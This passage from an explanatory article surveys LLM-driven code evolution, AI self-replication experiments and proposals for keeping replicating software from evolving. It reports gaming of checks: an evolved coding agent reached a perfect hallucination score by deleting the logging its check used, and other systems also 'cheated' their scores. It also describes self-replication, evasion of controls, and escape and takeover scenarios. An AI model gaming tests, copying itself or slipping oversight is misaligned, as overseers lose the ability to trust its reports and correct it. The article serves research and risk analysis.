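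The convergence was weak. It appeared only when the group combined many runs, and at the rate they measured, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Some of the convergence may also follow from the programs' improvement, because two programs that beat nearly all of the same opponents must have similar scores, even if they win in different ways.

The arms race was also simpler than one in nature, because old winners never adapted to new ones. But keeping old winners on the list helped prevent cycles in which three programs beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors. The full algorithm produced 77% fewer of these cycles than runs in which each new program faced only the latest winner.

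### The model's own habits

All 96 runs used the same model, so some of their similarity could come from the model's habits instead of selection. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) studied such habits by removing selection. They gave a model a small program for steering an agent around a grid, asked for a mutation, and accepted any valid result as the next parent, repeating this 300 times per chain.

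They counted the distinct programs in each chain and also the distinct structures, ignoring details such as whether the agent turns left or right. For comparison, they replaced random parts of the same programs with randomly generated code, which was also valid because the language was simple and the method followed its rules.

| Source of the mutations | Average number of distinct programs | Average number of distinct structures |
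|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | About 270 | About 143 |
| Model asked for "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| Model asked for "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| Model asked for "a small mutation" | 52 | 1.7 |

The first of these prompts was unusual. Across 50 wordings and three starting programs, 87% of the chains visited fewer than 20 structures. One chain alternated between the same two programs for most of its length. Prompts that seemed to mean the same thing could give very different results, so it would be hard to choose a good one without testing it.

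The choice of model mattered too. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs, all with the same structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning on produced up to 301 programs and 225 structures. But the group ran only one chain for each combination of model and prompt, so the ranking of models is uncertain. The experiment also used one very small programming language and measured code rather than behaviour.

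When independent populations share a language model that writes their mutations, the same trait taking over in many of them is weaker evidence of selection. The model may tend to write that trait because of its training and instructions, which can make the trait common even if it does nothing for the score.

In the Core War experiment, the evolved programs' rising success against human-written ones points to selection, as does the lack of convergence in their code. But Kumar and colleagues did not report a control with random mutations or one without battles. Repeating the 96 runs with a different model would show whether the new runs converge on the same behaviour. Gurkan and colleagues suggest that selection can hide a model's tendency to repeat itself, and the grid of different behaviours may also have hidden it.

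### Agents that edit their own code

In *Digital Red Queen*, the program that evolves and the model that changes it are separate. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) brought them closer together by evolving coding agents, which are language models connected to tools for reading, editing and running code. The model stayed fixed, and the genome was the agent's own Python code, which defined its tools, instructions and way of working.

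The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for real agents, so Zhang and colleagues used tests instead. Their system keeps an archive of agents and chooses a parent from it, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent analyses its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code. The system then tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

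An agent that loses this ability leaves no descendants, much like an Avida organism with a broken copying loop. These agents therefore carry out part of their own reproduction. But an outside program still creates the copies and chooses the parents, and the agents could not change its rules.

The best of 80 new agents solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included more precise editing tools and a procedure for trying a task several times and choosing the best answer. They also helped a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench sample with the evolved agent and 19% with the original.

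Two control experiments did worse than the full system. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements to the agents could not improve later editing. In the other, the system kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive. The archive mattered because two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, much as the route to EQU in Avida passed through harmful mutations.

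These systems need far fewer variants than random mutation does, but each variant takes much longer. The coding agents improved substantially after 80 variants, whereas the Avida populations that could evolve EQU each went through millions of genomes. But the SWE-bench run took about two weeks, or roughly four hours per variant. The tasks are too different for these figures to measure the advantage of using a model, and Zhang and colleagues did not test random edits. Still, 80 random edits probably would not have produced similar gains, because random edits would break most Python programs.

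### A perfect score without the repair

Zhang and colleagues also tried to remove a fault in the agents through evolution. During long tasks, the model sometimes wrote text that looked like the output of a tool it had never run, including reports that tests had passed. The researchers scored each agent from 0 to 2 on how well it avoided this, and ran the system for 150 iterations.

One agent made real progress on the fault and scored 1.67. Another scored a perfect 2 after two modifications, but the fault remained. This second agent had removed the record-keeping that the check relied on, despite instructions not to. Its new code appeared to store the same records more tidily, so the model may not have been trying to defeat the check.

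Random mutation also produced organisms that got past Ofria's screen, but random changes can't be aimed at a test. A language model can read a description of the goal, and sometimes the scoring code, so it can aim its changes at the score from the start. In this experiment, the researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, which would make no difference to random mutation. They report that this sort of cheating was more frequent when the code was visible, but give no counts.

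Other studies suggest that false improvements are common when models repeatedly revise code. *SpecBench* (2026) includes an earlier study by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI, which found that scores rose without any gain on the real task in 73.8% of attempts to speed up code for graphics processors and 46.8% of attempts on a set of algorithm problems. These figures may include code that was merely too specialised for the test as well as code that exploited a flaw in it.

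*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how people used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs with language models. Before each experiment, a second model checked the proposed scoring method for known loopholes. It caught many, but new ones still commonly appeared during runs. One user said that when they thought the system was doing well, it was often "cheating."

### Did later systems reduce the problem?

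The main successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine have focused on improving performance. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by the success of all its descendants. This helps it find agents that score poorly themselves but lead to better ones.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changed how agents decide what to edit. Earlier systems usually showed an agent one failed task at a time. The new system compares an agent's results on different tasks, and different agents' attempts at the same task. Comparing tasks helps because when an agent fails a task that relies on five of its parts, any of the five could be at fault. If it also fails a second task that shares only one of those parts, that part is the most likely cause.

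With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the score on Polyglot rose from 50.8% to 93.3%. The score reached in 2025 was 30.7%, but the starting agent was much weaker then. The method gives agents more evidence about their failures, but it doesn't stop them from exploiting a faulty test.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements, which the Darwin Gödel Machine had kept fixed. The new system did about as well as its predecessor on Polyglot, and it also worked on other tasks without special adjustments. Its accuracy at predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper rose from 0 to 71% on new papers, although part of this gain came from learning to answer in the required format.

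Testing on new tasks is a useful safeguard, because a trick that exploits one set of tests may fail on another. But if the new tasks had used the same check, they would not have exposed the agent that removed its own records. In the main experiments in *Hyperagents*, the agents also could not change the scoring or the choice of parents, although a preliminary experiment let them try to improve how parents were chosen.

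Another approach is to stop cheating variants from reproducing. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes Vesper, a system in which a second agent reads the code of every program that passes the test. If this agent judges that a program exploits the scoring, the system won't use it as a parent. This screen is like Ofria's, but it examines the code as well as the result. It could catch tricks that a score misses, but cheating programs that get past the second agent can still reproduce, and their high scores make them likely parents.

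A different problem is that selecting for one trait can neglect another. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by evolving agents to write code that both works and resists attacks, and scoring the two separately. The final selection compares agents by their weaker score, so an agent that scores 60% on both beats one that scores 90% for working code and 40% for security, even though its average is lower. During evolution, the system also keeps agents that suit different priorities, so those good at security don't have to compete directly with those good at writing working code.

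This method beat competing ones by more than 10% on two tests of secure programming, though the gain also depended on other parts of the system. When the group selected for working code alone, security improved only slightly. Separate scores can therefore protect a trait that a single score would miss, but an agent could still exploit a flaw in either test.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues more pessimistically that variants that lose safety features may score higher and leave more descendants, because those features can slow an agent down or make it refuse more tasks. If a variant also gains a way to exploit the score, its descendants inherit that too. Yu and colleagues' experiment suggests that selection for performance doesn't always work against safety, since security improved slightly and better designs often improved both performance and safety. The danger is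 greater when the score penalises delays or refusals, because removing a safety check then brings an immediate advantage.

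## Could AI systems copy themselves and evolve outside an experiment?

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite their own code, but an outside program made the copies and ran them. To be a self-replicator, an AI agent would have to make and run the copies itself. An agent consists of a language model and a program that connects it to tools. The model is mainly its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. A working copy needs the weights, the program and a machine powerful enough to run them. Tierra's simulator gave every new organism a processor, but an AI agent would have to pay for, borrow or break into a machine.

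### What replication tests measure

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a set of replication tests called RepliBench in 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers later tests, including simplified self-replication tests in which a model tries to copy itself across computing systems. Success rates on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computing resources. It also had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

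A model that passes 60% of the separate tests may replicate less than 60% of the time, because it has to complete every step. Suppose replication takes five steps, and a model completes each with probability 0.6, independently of the others. It completes all five with probability 0.6^5, or about 8%. If the probability is 0.9 per step, it completes all five about 59% of the time. Real agents can retry a failed step, but an early mistake can also make later steps fail.

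Whether a population grows depends on how many working copies each program leaves before someone removes it:

R = n × p

A program that makes n attempts to copy itself leaves R = np copies on average, where p is the chance that an attempt produces a copy that lasts long enough to make attempts of its own. If p is 8%, a program that makes 20 attempts leaves 1.6 copies on average, so the population grows. If defenders halve p, R falls to 0.8 and the population dies out. A low success rate is therefore not very reassuring if programs can make many attempts. A high score in a test doesn't show that a population would grow, because the computers' owners might soon find and delete the copies.

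### Replication on cheap devices

By 2026, researchers had combined more of the steps. Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* describes a Palisade Research report that AI models could copy themselves onto other machines without human help.

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, on whether a model could spread across cheap connected devices such as TV boxes and smart ovens. A model with nine billion weights got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion weights could complete many of the steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in a simplified test.

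Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură* describes two other experiments. In one, the researchers ran a single model with 26 billion weights across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. In the other, one model coordinated the spread of a different model to eight available machines on a virtual network in four of five trials.

If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026. Self-replicating small models might follow soon after, with a population that doubles in days.

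Engadget points out that the test network was emulated and that breaking into its machines was trivial. Michael Bailey, who studied the Mirai worm, told Engadget that "self-replicating" was "somewhat of a misnomer", partly because the researchers split the model across devices. No single TV box holds a working copy, so a whole group of boxes would have to produce another group. The group would also need spares, because if each of its 15 boxes had a 1% chance of going offline on any given day, it would lose at least one on about 14% of days.

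The virtual-network experiment also did not show self-replication, because one model copied a different model, not itself. The two together could be a self-replicator if each copy included both models.

Outside experts disagreed about how serious the threat was. Chris Canal, who runs a company that evaluates AI models, told Engadget he would have expected it to become a real worry around the summer of 2027. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the post, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said the likelihood was unknown, but neither zero nor a certainty.

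The forecast depends on small models continuing to improve and on success in simplified tests carrying over to real networks. Past progress gives some support to the first assumption, but controlled experiments can't establish the second.

### Where inherited variation would come from

Even a program that spread to a million devices would not necessarily evolve, because computers copy files almost perfectly. A model with nine billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 144 billion bits. If one bit in 10^15 came out wrong and got past the error checks, only about one copy in 7,000 would contain an error, whereas Avida's ancestor averaged one mutation for every four or five offspring. A single wrong bit would change one weight out of nine billion, probably with no noticeable effect.

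Useful variation would therefore have to come mainly from changes that people or agents make.

| What changes | How it changes | When later copies inherit the change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training, known as fine-tuning | When the new weights are part of the copy |
| Prompts | A person or the agent rewrites the instructions | When the copy receives the new instructions |
| Memory | The agent saves notes about what it has done | When the copy receives the notes |
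| Tools and code | The agent edits its program or adds code from elsewhere | When the copy runs the new program |

How a program copies itself determines which changes its copies inherit. Zhou and Freeman mention that a program could carry its weights with it or download them again from a public site. If it downloads them, every copy starts with the published weights and loses any fine-tuning its parent had, so only its prompts, memory and code could evolve. Fine-tuning also usually takes much more computing power than running a model, so it would be hard to do on a group of TV boxes.

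The inherited adaptations and rising success rates in Anthropic's experiments don't show that selection occurred. A single lineage can improve by accumulating useful notes, even if no variant outcompetes another.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of evolution. In "Darwinian" evolution, selection acts on existing variants. In "Lamarckian" evolution, later models or agents inherit improvements that earlier ones learned. In "agent-directed" evolution, the agents themselves choose where to focus the search for improvements.

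An equation that George Price published in 1970 shows how selection and changes between parent and copy add up:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is a trait, w is the number of copies a variant leaves, and Δz is the average difference between a variant and its copies. A bar means the population average, Cov is the covariance and E is the average over all variants. The first term measures selection, and the second measures change during copying.

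Suppose 90% of the agents in a population ask a person for permission before they use a new machine. Each agent that asks leaves one copy, while those that don't ask leave an average of 1.2. Selection alone reduces the share that ask to 88.2% in one generation. If agents also remove the habit from 5% of the copies that would have inherited it, the share falls to 83.8%. If people instead restore the habit in a fifth of the copies that lack it, the share rises to 90.6%. Deliberate changes like these can affect the share more than a 20% difference in reproduction does.

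### How long evolution would take

If a population of programs doubled every three days and nothing stopped it, one program would become about a million in 60 days. Counting each doubling as one generation, a variant with a 5% advantage would take about 14 months to grow from 1 in 1,000 to half the population. The programs might run out of vulnerable devices long before then. After that, selection could continue only as owners cleaned or replaced devices and surviving programs spread to new ones.

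A variant whose numbers doubled relative to its rivals every generation would need only about a month. An agent that rewrote its own code might also find an improvement within a single generation and pass it on to all its copies.

Agents could reproduce more easily by copying only their instructions and memory while using a model that someone else runs. In an online discussion, *Personality self-replicators*, one participant expects such agents to be "r-selected", a biological term for organisms that produce many offspring and invest little in each, as weeds do. The participant thinks they would immediately fill any niche that could support a few of them. This seems plausible because each copy is only a few text files, but the agents would be unable to act if the company running the model cut them off.

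### The argument of "Evolvable AI"

In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published "Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution" in the journal PNAS. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, they warned that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution might soon emerge. Szathmáry helped develop the theory of major transitions, which concerns changes in the units that reproduce, such as from single cells to multicellular organisms.

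The argument has six main steps:

1. Anything that replicates, varies, passes on its differences and undergoes selection can evolve, whatever it is made of.
2. AI research is supplying these ingredients.
3. AI systems could evolve quickly, because they can acquire useful code instead of waiting for random mutations.
4. If people choose which variants reproduce, as breeders do, they have some control, but breeding can still go wrong.
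5. If variants compete without oversight, as in an ecosystem, selection favours whatever helps them spread.
6. Systems that start under human control could escape it and begin to compete in this way.

Tierra and Avida already support the claim that evolution doesn't need biological material. The abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* lists developments in AI research such as evolutionary searches for prompts and models, learning rules that improve themselves, and agents that deploy themselves. Each supplies part of what evolution needs, but a system would have to combine several to evolve without people. The abstract also suggests that the result could be a kind of "Life 2.0", but the warning about control doesn't depend on that, because even a fairly simple self-replicator could be hard to remove.

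Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares borrowed code to genes for antibiotic resistance, which bacteria can acquire from unrelated bacteria, to explain the argument about speed. A language model might identify an ability it needed and find code that provided it. The macro viruses of the 1990s picked up foreign code by accident, usually without benefit. A model that chose code for what it does should succeed more often, but nobody has shown that this would sustain a long line of improvements outside human control.

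*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) explains why breeding could fail. People have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a variant fails once in 100,000 uses. A thousand tests would have only about a 1% chance of revealing the failure, but a million uses would produce about ten failures. If the variant does better than its rivals in every other way, people will probably choose it, and its descendants will inherit the fault.

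The fault would then spread by hitchhiking. The danger is greater if the fault and the advantage have the same cause. Müller and colleagues argue that there is a trade-off between a system's usefulness and people's ability to control it. If they are right, choosing the most useful variants would steadily reduce control.

They also argue that a deceptive system could gain influence over people and use it to become able to replicate with inherited variation. As evidence that the threat is close, they cite reports of AI systems that copied themselves without an explicit prompt, and of systems that made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. AISI's lack of evidence for spontaneous attempts doesn't necessarily contradict these reports, because a system may copy itself to reach a goal that someone gave it.

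Müller and colleagues acknowledge that these abilities did not come from evolution. Developers have trained models to write code and complete long tasks, and copying software uses many of the same skills. An AI system could therefore become good at copying itself before it had evolved at all outside human control.

In practice, it may be hard to tell whether people are still in control. A company might let an agent start copies of itself when there is more work and delete copies that cost too much to run. The company sets these rules, but if nobody checks how the surviving agents behave, traits it never considered could spread. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) therefore call for measurable criteria for deciding when a system is capable enough of evolving to need special controls.

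### Would selection favour selfish AI?

AI systems might also evolve harmful traits without escaping. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between companies and between militaries would favour such traits. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and defines selfish traits as those that expand the influence of AI systems at people's expense. A system can have such traits without any selfish motive. In one example, an AI system helps people develop successors that are more intelligent but also harder to understand. People choose the successors for their intelligence and lose some control as a result.

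The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who has written on evolution, takes the general idea seriously. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he compares it with instrumental convergence, the argument that intelligent systems will seek survival and power because these help with almost any goal. He thinks that argument depends on contested assumptions about intelligence and motivation, whereas natural selection has repeatedly produced selfish and aggressive creatures.

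But Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, argue that AI development is more like domestication. Using Godfrey-Smith's work, they treat evolution as Darwinian to different degrees, depending partly on how far intelligent agents direct it. Breeders can select for obedience and remove aggressive animals, and AI developers can do much the same with models, so competition between developers doesn't have to produce selfish systems. Boudry and Friederich still accept that AI systems could be very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without supervision.

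A simple model, which is this reference's own, helps separate the two positions. Let a variant's growth rate be

g = h + a − r

where h is the rate at which people copy it, a is the rate at which it copies itself, and r is the rate at which copies disappear, including those that people delete.

For ordinary published models, a is close to zero. *Darwin's LLMs*, by bturtel, argues that these models already vary, inherit traits from the models they descend from, and undergo selection when developers choose between them. The most popular have millions of downloads and the least popular have none. But this selection acts through h, because people decide which models to download and modify. A model that resisted its users would probably become less common.

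But human choice doesn't guarantee that people get what they want. They can only select against traits they notice, and Ofria's organisms got past his screen by behaving differently during the test. People may also accept a trait they dislike because it comes with something they value, as with the successors that are harder to understand. Or they may choose a trait that benefits them but harms others. For example, a company might prefer an agent that keeps customers talking for longer, even if this is bad for the customers.

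Hendrycks is therefore right that unwanted traits can spread through competition between developers. But this doesn't establish that AI systems will evolve the drives for self-preservation and dominance found in wild animals. When people do the selecting, those drives would spread only if they made people more likely to copy a system or less likely to remove it. That could happen if, for example, users became attached to a system and opposed its replacement. Obvious attempts to resist control, though, would usually make a system less popular.

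The situation changes when a system can copy itself. Suppose a trait lowers h by 0.02 per day because people dislike it, but raises a by 0.05. If the removal rate stays the same, the trait still spreads. People's control over reproduction can therefore weaken gradually, even while they still choose and copy many of the systems. In a population that had fully escaped, h would be close to zero, and people would affect selection only by removing programs. Evading detection would then be an advantage, and being useful to people would help a program only if it made them less likely to remove it.

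An escaped model would start with the traits its developers gave it, including any obedience. Selection would gradually eliminate these traits only if they reduced reproduction or made the model more likely to be removed, and changes the agents made to themselves might eliminate them sooner. This starting point is one way AI differs from the virus that caused COVID-19, to which Müller and colleagues compare it. They agree with Boudry that the virus had already evolved in animals before it reached people, while AI systems may be only beginning to evolve. They say their comparison was about prevention, because scientists knew before the pandemic how new diseases could reach people, and stricter rules could have restricted those routes.

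Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat, but thinks the PNAS paper overstated how close it is. Müller and colleagues reply that nobody should wait for certainty when the worst outcomes include the collapse of society. They cite the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. The principle is a reasonable basis for acting before anyone can show that AI systems are evolving outside experiments. But it doesn't justify every restriction, since the cost of a measure and its chance of working still matter.

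## Can replicating software be kept from evolving?

Software evolves only if it replicates, its copies inherit differences, and some variants leave more copies than others. Removing any one of these conditions stops evolution. Researchers have proposed ways to remove each of them, first for digital organisms and for tiny factories that would build copies of themselves, and more recently for AI systems.

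### Running organisms only on a virtual machine

Ray gave three reasons for not running Tierra's organisms directly on a real processor. The most urgent was that they might evolve into viruses or worms that would be hard to eradicate because their genomes kept changing. They would also become obsolete along with the processor, whereas a virtual machine can move to new hardware. Finally, ordinary machine code is so brittle that it might not support much evolution, which Ray acknowledged could make the other two reasons irrelevant.

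He argued that organisms on a virtual machine are "nothing more than data" to the real computer and no more dangerous than a text file. The virtual machine confines their evolution without reducing their ability to adapt inside the soup.

Ray's argument assumes that the organisms can run only on the virtual machine and that nothing they do there affects the computer outside it. A flaw in the simulator, such as a failure to check an address before writing to it, could make the second assumption false. Ray based his argument on the system's design, not on attempts to break out of it.

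The protection can fail even without such a flaw, as it did with the macro viruses of the 1990s. They too ran only inside another program, but that program, Microsoft Word, was already on a great many computers and let macros copy themselves between documents. An AI model's weights are likewise only data until a program runs them, but such programs are widely available, and developers connect agents to tools so that they can act on other systems. Cutting those connections would restore much of the containment but make agents much less useful.

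### Keeping something essential out of reach

A self-replicator can also depend on something that people control. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe a "broadcast architecture", in which a machine receives its building instructions from outside instead of carrying them. The machine stops copying itself if the broadcast stops. Because it carries no instructions, it also can't pass altered ones to its copies.

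Another option is to withhold a material that the replicator needs. *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, by Ellery and Eiben, discusses a proposed machine that would copy itself on the Moon. It would need sodium and chlorine, which are scarce there, so people on Earth could stop the copying by no longer sending salt.

Withholding instructions is a weaker safeguard for software, because a program can save them and pass them on. An AI system that downloads its weights from a server for every copy no longer needs the server once it saves the file. Restricting access to processors may work better, because a program can't duplicate them, but it may be able to rent or break into more.

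### Checking copies for errors

A copying system can detect errors by calculating a short number, called a checksum, from each copy and comparing it with the correct value. If an error changes an n-bit checksum to a random value, the faulty copy passes with probability 2^−n. For 32 bits, that is about 1 in 4.3 billion. The Avida populations that could evolve EQU each produced about 12 million genomes. Even if every one had contained an error, a 32-bit check would have had about a 0.3% chance of passing even one.

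Systems can also repair errors. The simplest method that Ellery and Eiben describe stores the message three times and takes a majority vote on each bit. If each stored bit is wrong one time in a million, the vote is wrong about three times in a trillion. More efficient codes need less memory, and a standard combination of codes for spacecraft uses about 2.3 bits per message bit.

One participant in the online discussion *Nature abhors an immutable replicator usually* argues that, with slightly more resources, computers could copy themselves without error until the end of the universe. The mathematics of error correction makes this plausible for random errors in stored data. But an error-correcting code can't correct errors if the program that applies it stops working.

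A check is therefore less reliable if it is part of the genome. A parent with a working check rejects any faulty copy, including one whose own check is broken. But the check can also be damaged after a copy has passed. If it took up a tenth of the genome, random bit flips at Tierra's usual rate would damage it in one or two of 375 organisms per generation. Some of these organisms would stop rejecting errors and pass on the broken check.

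Selection could favour mutants that skip the check, because checking takes time. If it added five instructions of work for each of the 80 instructions that Tierra's ancestor copies, the first copy would take 1,239 instructions instead of 839. A mutant that skipped the check would make copies about 48% faster, and its type could grow from 1 in 1,000 to half the population in about 18 generations. The check would not offset this advantage, because it discards faulty copies without producing more working ones.

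A check outside the organism's control avoids this problem. Such a check can work in Avida's simulated world because the system handles every birth and can discard offspring that differ from their parents, but nobody supervises every copy made on the internet.

Checksums also offer little protection against deliberate changes. An agent that edits its own code could calculate a new checksum and replace the old one. A digital signature is harder to replace, because creating one requires a secret key that the developer can keep elsewhere. But a signature stops altered copies only on machines that refuse to run software without a valid one.

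Perfect copying prevents any adaptation by mutation and selection, so people would have to write and approve every improvement. It also preserves any faults in the original. The copies can still spread, and ordinary computer viruses do a lot of damage that way without evolving.

### Designing self-replicators that can't evolve

The most detailed proposals for preventing evolution came from nanotechnology, where some researchers imagined molecular machines that could build copies of themselves. In 2000, the Foresight Institute, which promotes the field, published guidelines that called for error-free copying and discouraged mutation outside sealed laboratories. The institute also recommended that a machine carrying its own plans encrypt them, so that any copying error would turn them into nonsense.

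Encryption is meant to make the plans brittle, whereas Ray designed Tierra's language to tolerate mutations. But with some common encryption methods, a one-bit error in the encrypted text changes only one bit of the decoded text. An error could also occur after decoding.

Freitas and Merkle, who helped draft the guidelines, recommend removing other features that help populations evolve. They would give genomes a fixed length and little redundancy, and prevent different kinds of self-replicator from exchanging code. In 1989, Merkle had already advised against sexual reproduction. Freitas and Merkle also suggest using plans that describe the finished machine rather than the steps for building it. In a sequence of steps, one early change can alter much of the result, so mutations can have a wide range of effects for selection to act on.

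They argue that self-replication and evolvability are separate achievements. Von Neumann wanted machines that could become more complex, so his design had to survive some mutations. A machine that only has to copy itself can be simpler. Eric Drexler, an early advocate of molecular manufacturing, thought making such a machine evolvable would be "a distinct and challenging goal".

But checking the plans may not be enough. Freitas and Merkle include Chris Phoenix's objection that a badly built robot arm might build other arms with the same defect, even though the plans are unchanged. Similarly, if a check on software agents covered only their weights, copies could still inherit changes through saved notes, prompts or tools. Checking everything would prevent this, but the agents could then no longer pass on anything they had learned.

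Nobody had built the molecular machines, so nobody could test these proposals directly. Software provides some indirect evidence:

- Computer viruses written in machine code combine accurate copying with brittle code, and they have rarely evolved without human help. This is the best evidence that the general approach can work.
- A brittle design can still leave something that spreads when it breaks, as the single-instruction loops in Core World did.
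- Nearly all the self-replicators that random searches found in Avida could evolve, but Avida's language tolerates mutations, so this doesn't show how a deliberately brittle design would do.

Ellery and Eiben suggest that engineers might be able to build a self-replicator for which every mutation is fatal. A researcher could test this by writing one in Avida with encrypted code and exposing it to high mutation rates. Such a replicator would gain nothing from mutation and would cope badly with damage. Without harmless mutations, it would reach the error threshold at a shorter genome length.

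Ellery and Eiben doubt that error correction can do more than slow evolution, because some errors will eventually get through if a population grows large enough. They therefore propose also limiting the number of generations. That limit is part of the inherited information, so they would protect it by storing several copies and taking a majority vote.

### Controlling which variants reproduce

People can also allow variation but decide which variants reproduce. *Robot Evolution* proposes that evolving robots should reproduce only in a central facility. The operators could limit the number built each day, test new robots before releasing them, and shut the facility down to stop evolution. Ellery and Eiben point out, however, that robots already released would keep working.

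Under full centralisation, the population can still adapt but cannot grow exponentially. If each of Ellery and Eiben's lunar machines made two more per generation, there would be about two million after 13 generations. They consider full centralisation impractical because losing that growth would remove much of the reason for building self-replicating machines.

"Evolvable AI" recommends controls on all three conditions, which Rana and Singh summarise as controlling replication, controlling heredity and reshaping selection. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the paper calls for reproduction to remain under absolute, centralised human control. Rana and Singh would add an "evolvability risk assessment" of the whole system around a model, since a model that can't evolve alone might do so as part of a larger system.

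The authors also see a limit to what breeding can achieve, because developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might help the systems escape human control. The traits farmers have selected for, such as larger fruit, more milk and calmer animals, don't help plants or livestock do so. The authors still consider breeding less likely to end in catastrophe than open competition, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*.

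A standard calculation from animal breeding shows how much the strength of the trade-off between performance and controllability matters. Suppose developers keep the top 10% of variants in each round, and the variants' traits are normally distributed and fully inherited. If developers select only for a high performance score, controllability falls whenever the two are negatively correlated. They can prevent this by selecting for controllability as well, but performance then improves more slowly.

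| Correlation between performance and controllability | Change in controllability per round, selecting on performance alone | Performance gain left if controllability is held steady |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 100% |
| −0.3 | −0.53 standard deviations | 95% |
| −0.6 | −1.05 standard deviations | 80% |
| −0.9 | −1.58 standard deviations | 44% |

If the trade-off is weak, keeping control means giving up little of the gain, but if it is strong, it means giving up more than half. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI systems, and Yu and colleagues' results on the security of evolved coding agents suggest it may not always be negative.

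The calculation also assumes that developers can measure controllability as accurately as performance. Ofria's successful screen in Avida tracked copying speed, which is much easier to measure than how controllable an AI system is.

TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports the "Evolvable AI" paper's warning that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select for traits that help systems escape. This is plausible, because variants that evade the controls leave more copies. But how often such a variant appears depends on how many copies the controls let through.

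Suppose an escaped program tries to copy itself 20 times, and people stop 99% of the attempts. It leaves 0.2 working copies on average, so its line dies out after about 25 attempts in total. Now suppose that one attempt in 1,000 produces a variant with a 10% chance of getting past the controls. A variant that got past them would leave two copies on average and could spread, but only about one escape in 400 would produce such a variant. If people stopped only 95.5% of attempts, the original line would still die out, but after about 200 attempts, and about one escape in 50 would produce a variant that got past the controls.

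Ellery and Eiben argue that "partial control is no control" and is even more dangerous, because it creates an illusion of control. False confidence is a real risk, but in this example, tighter though still imperfect control makes a dangerous variant eight times rarer. Reducing inherited variation would also help, because fewer attempts would produce a variant that could evade the controls.

All these measures depend on people choosing to use them. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, acknowledges that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most built-in controls. A 99.99% effective ban would leave development to the 0.01% who ignored it. He therefore also recommends monitoring and active defences, similar to antivirus software. But he warns that attackers may adapt to each new defence, as predators and prey adapt to each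 other.
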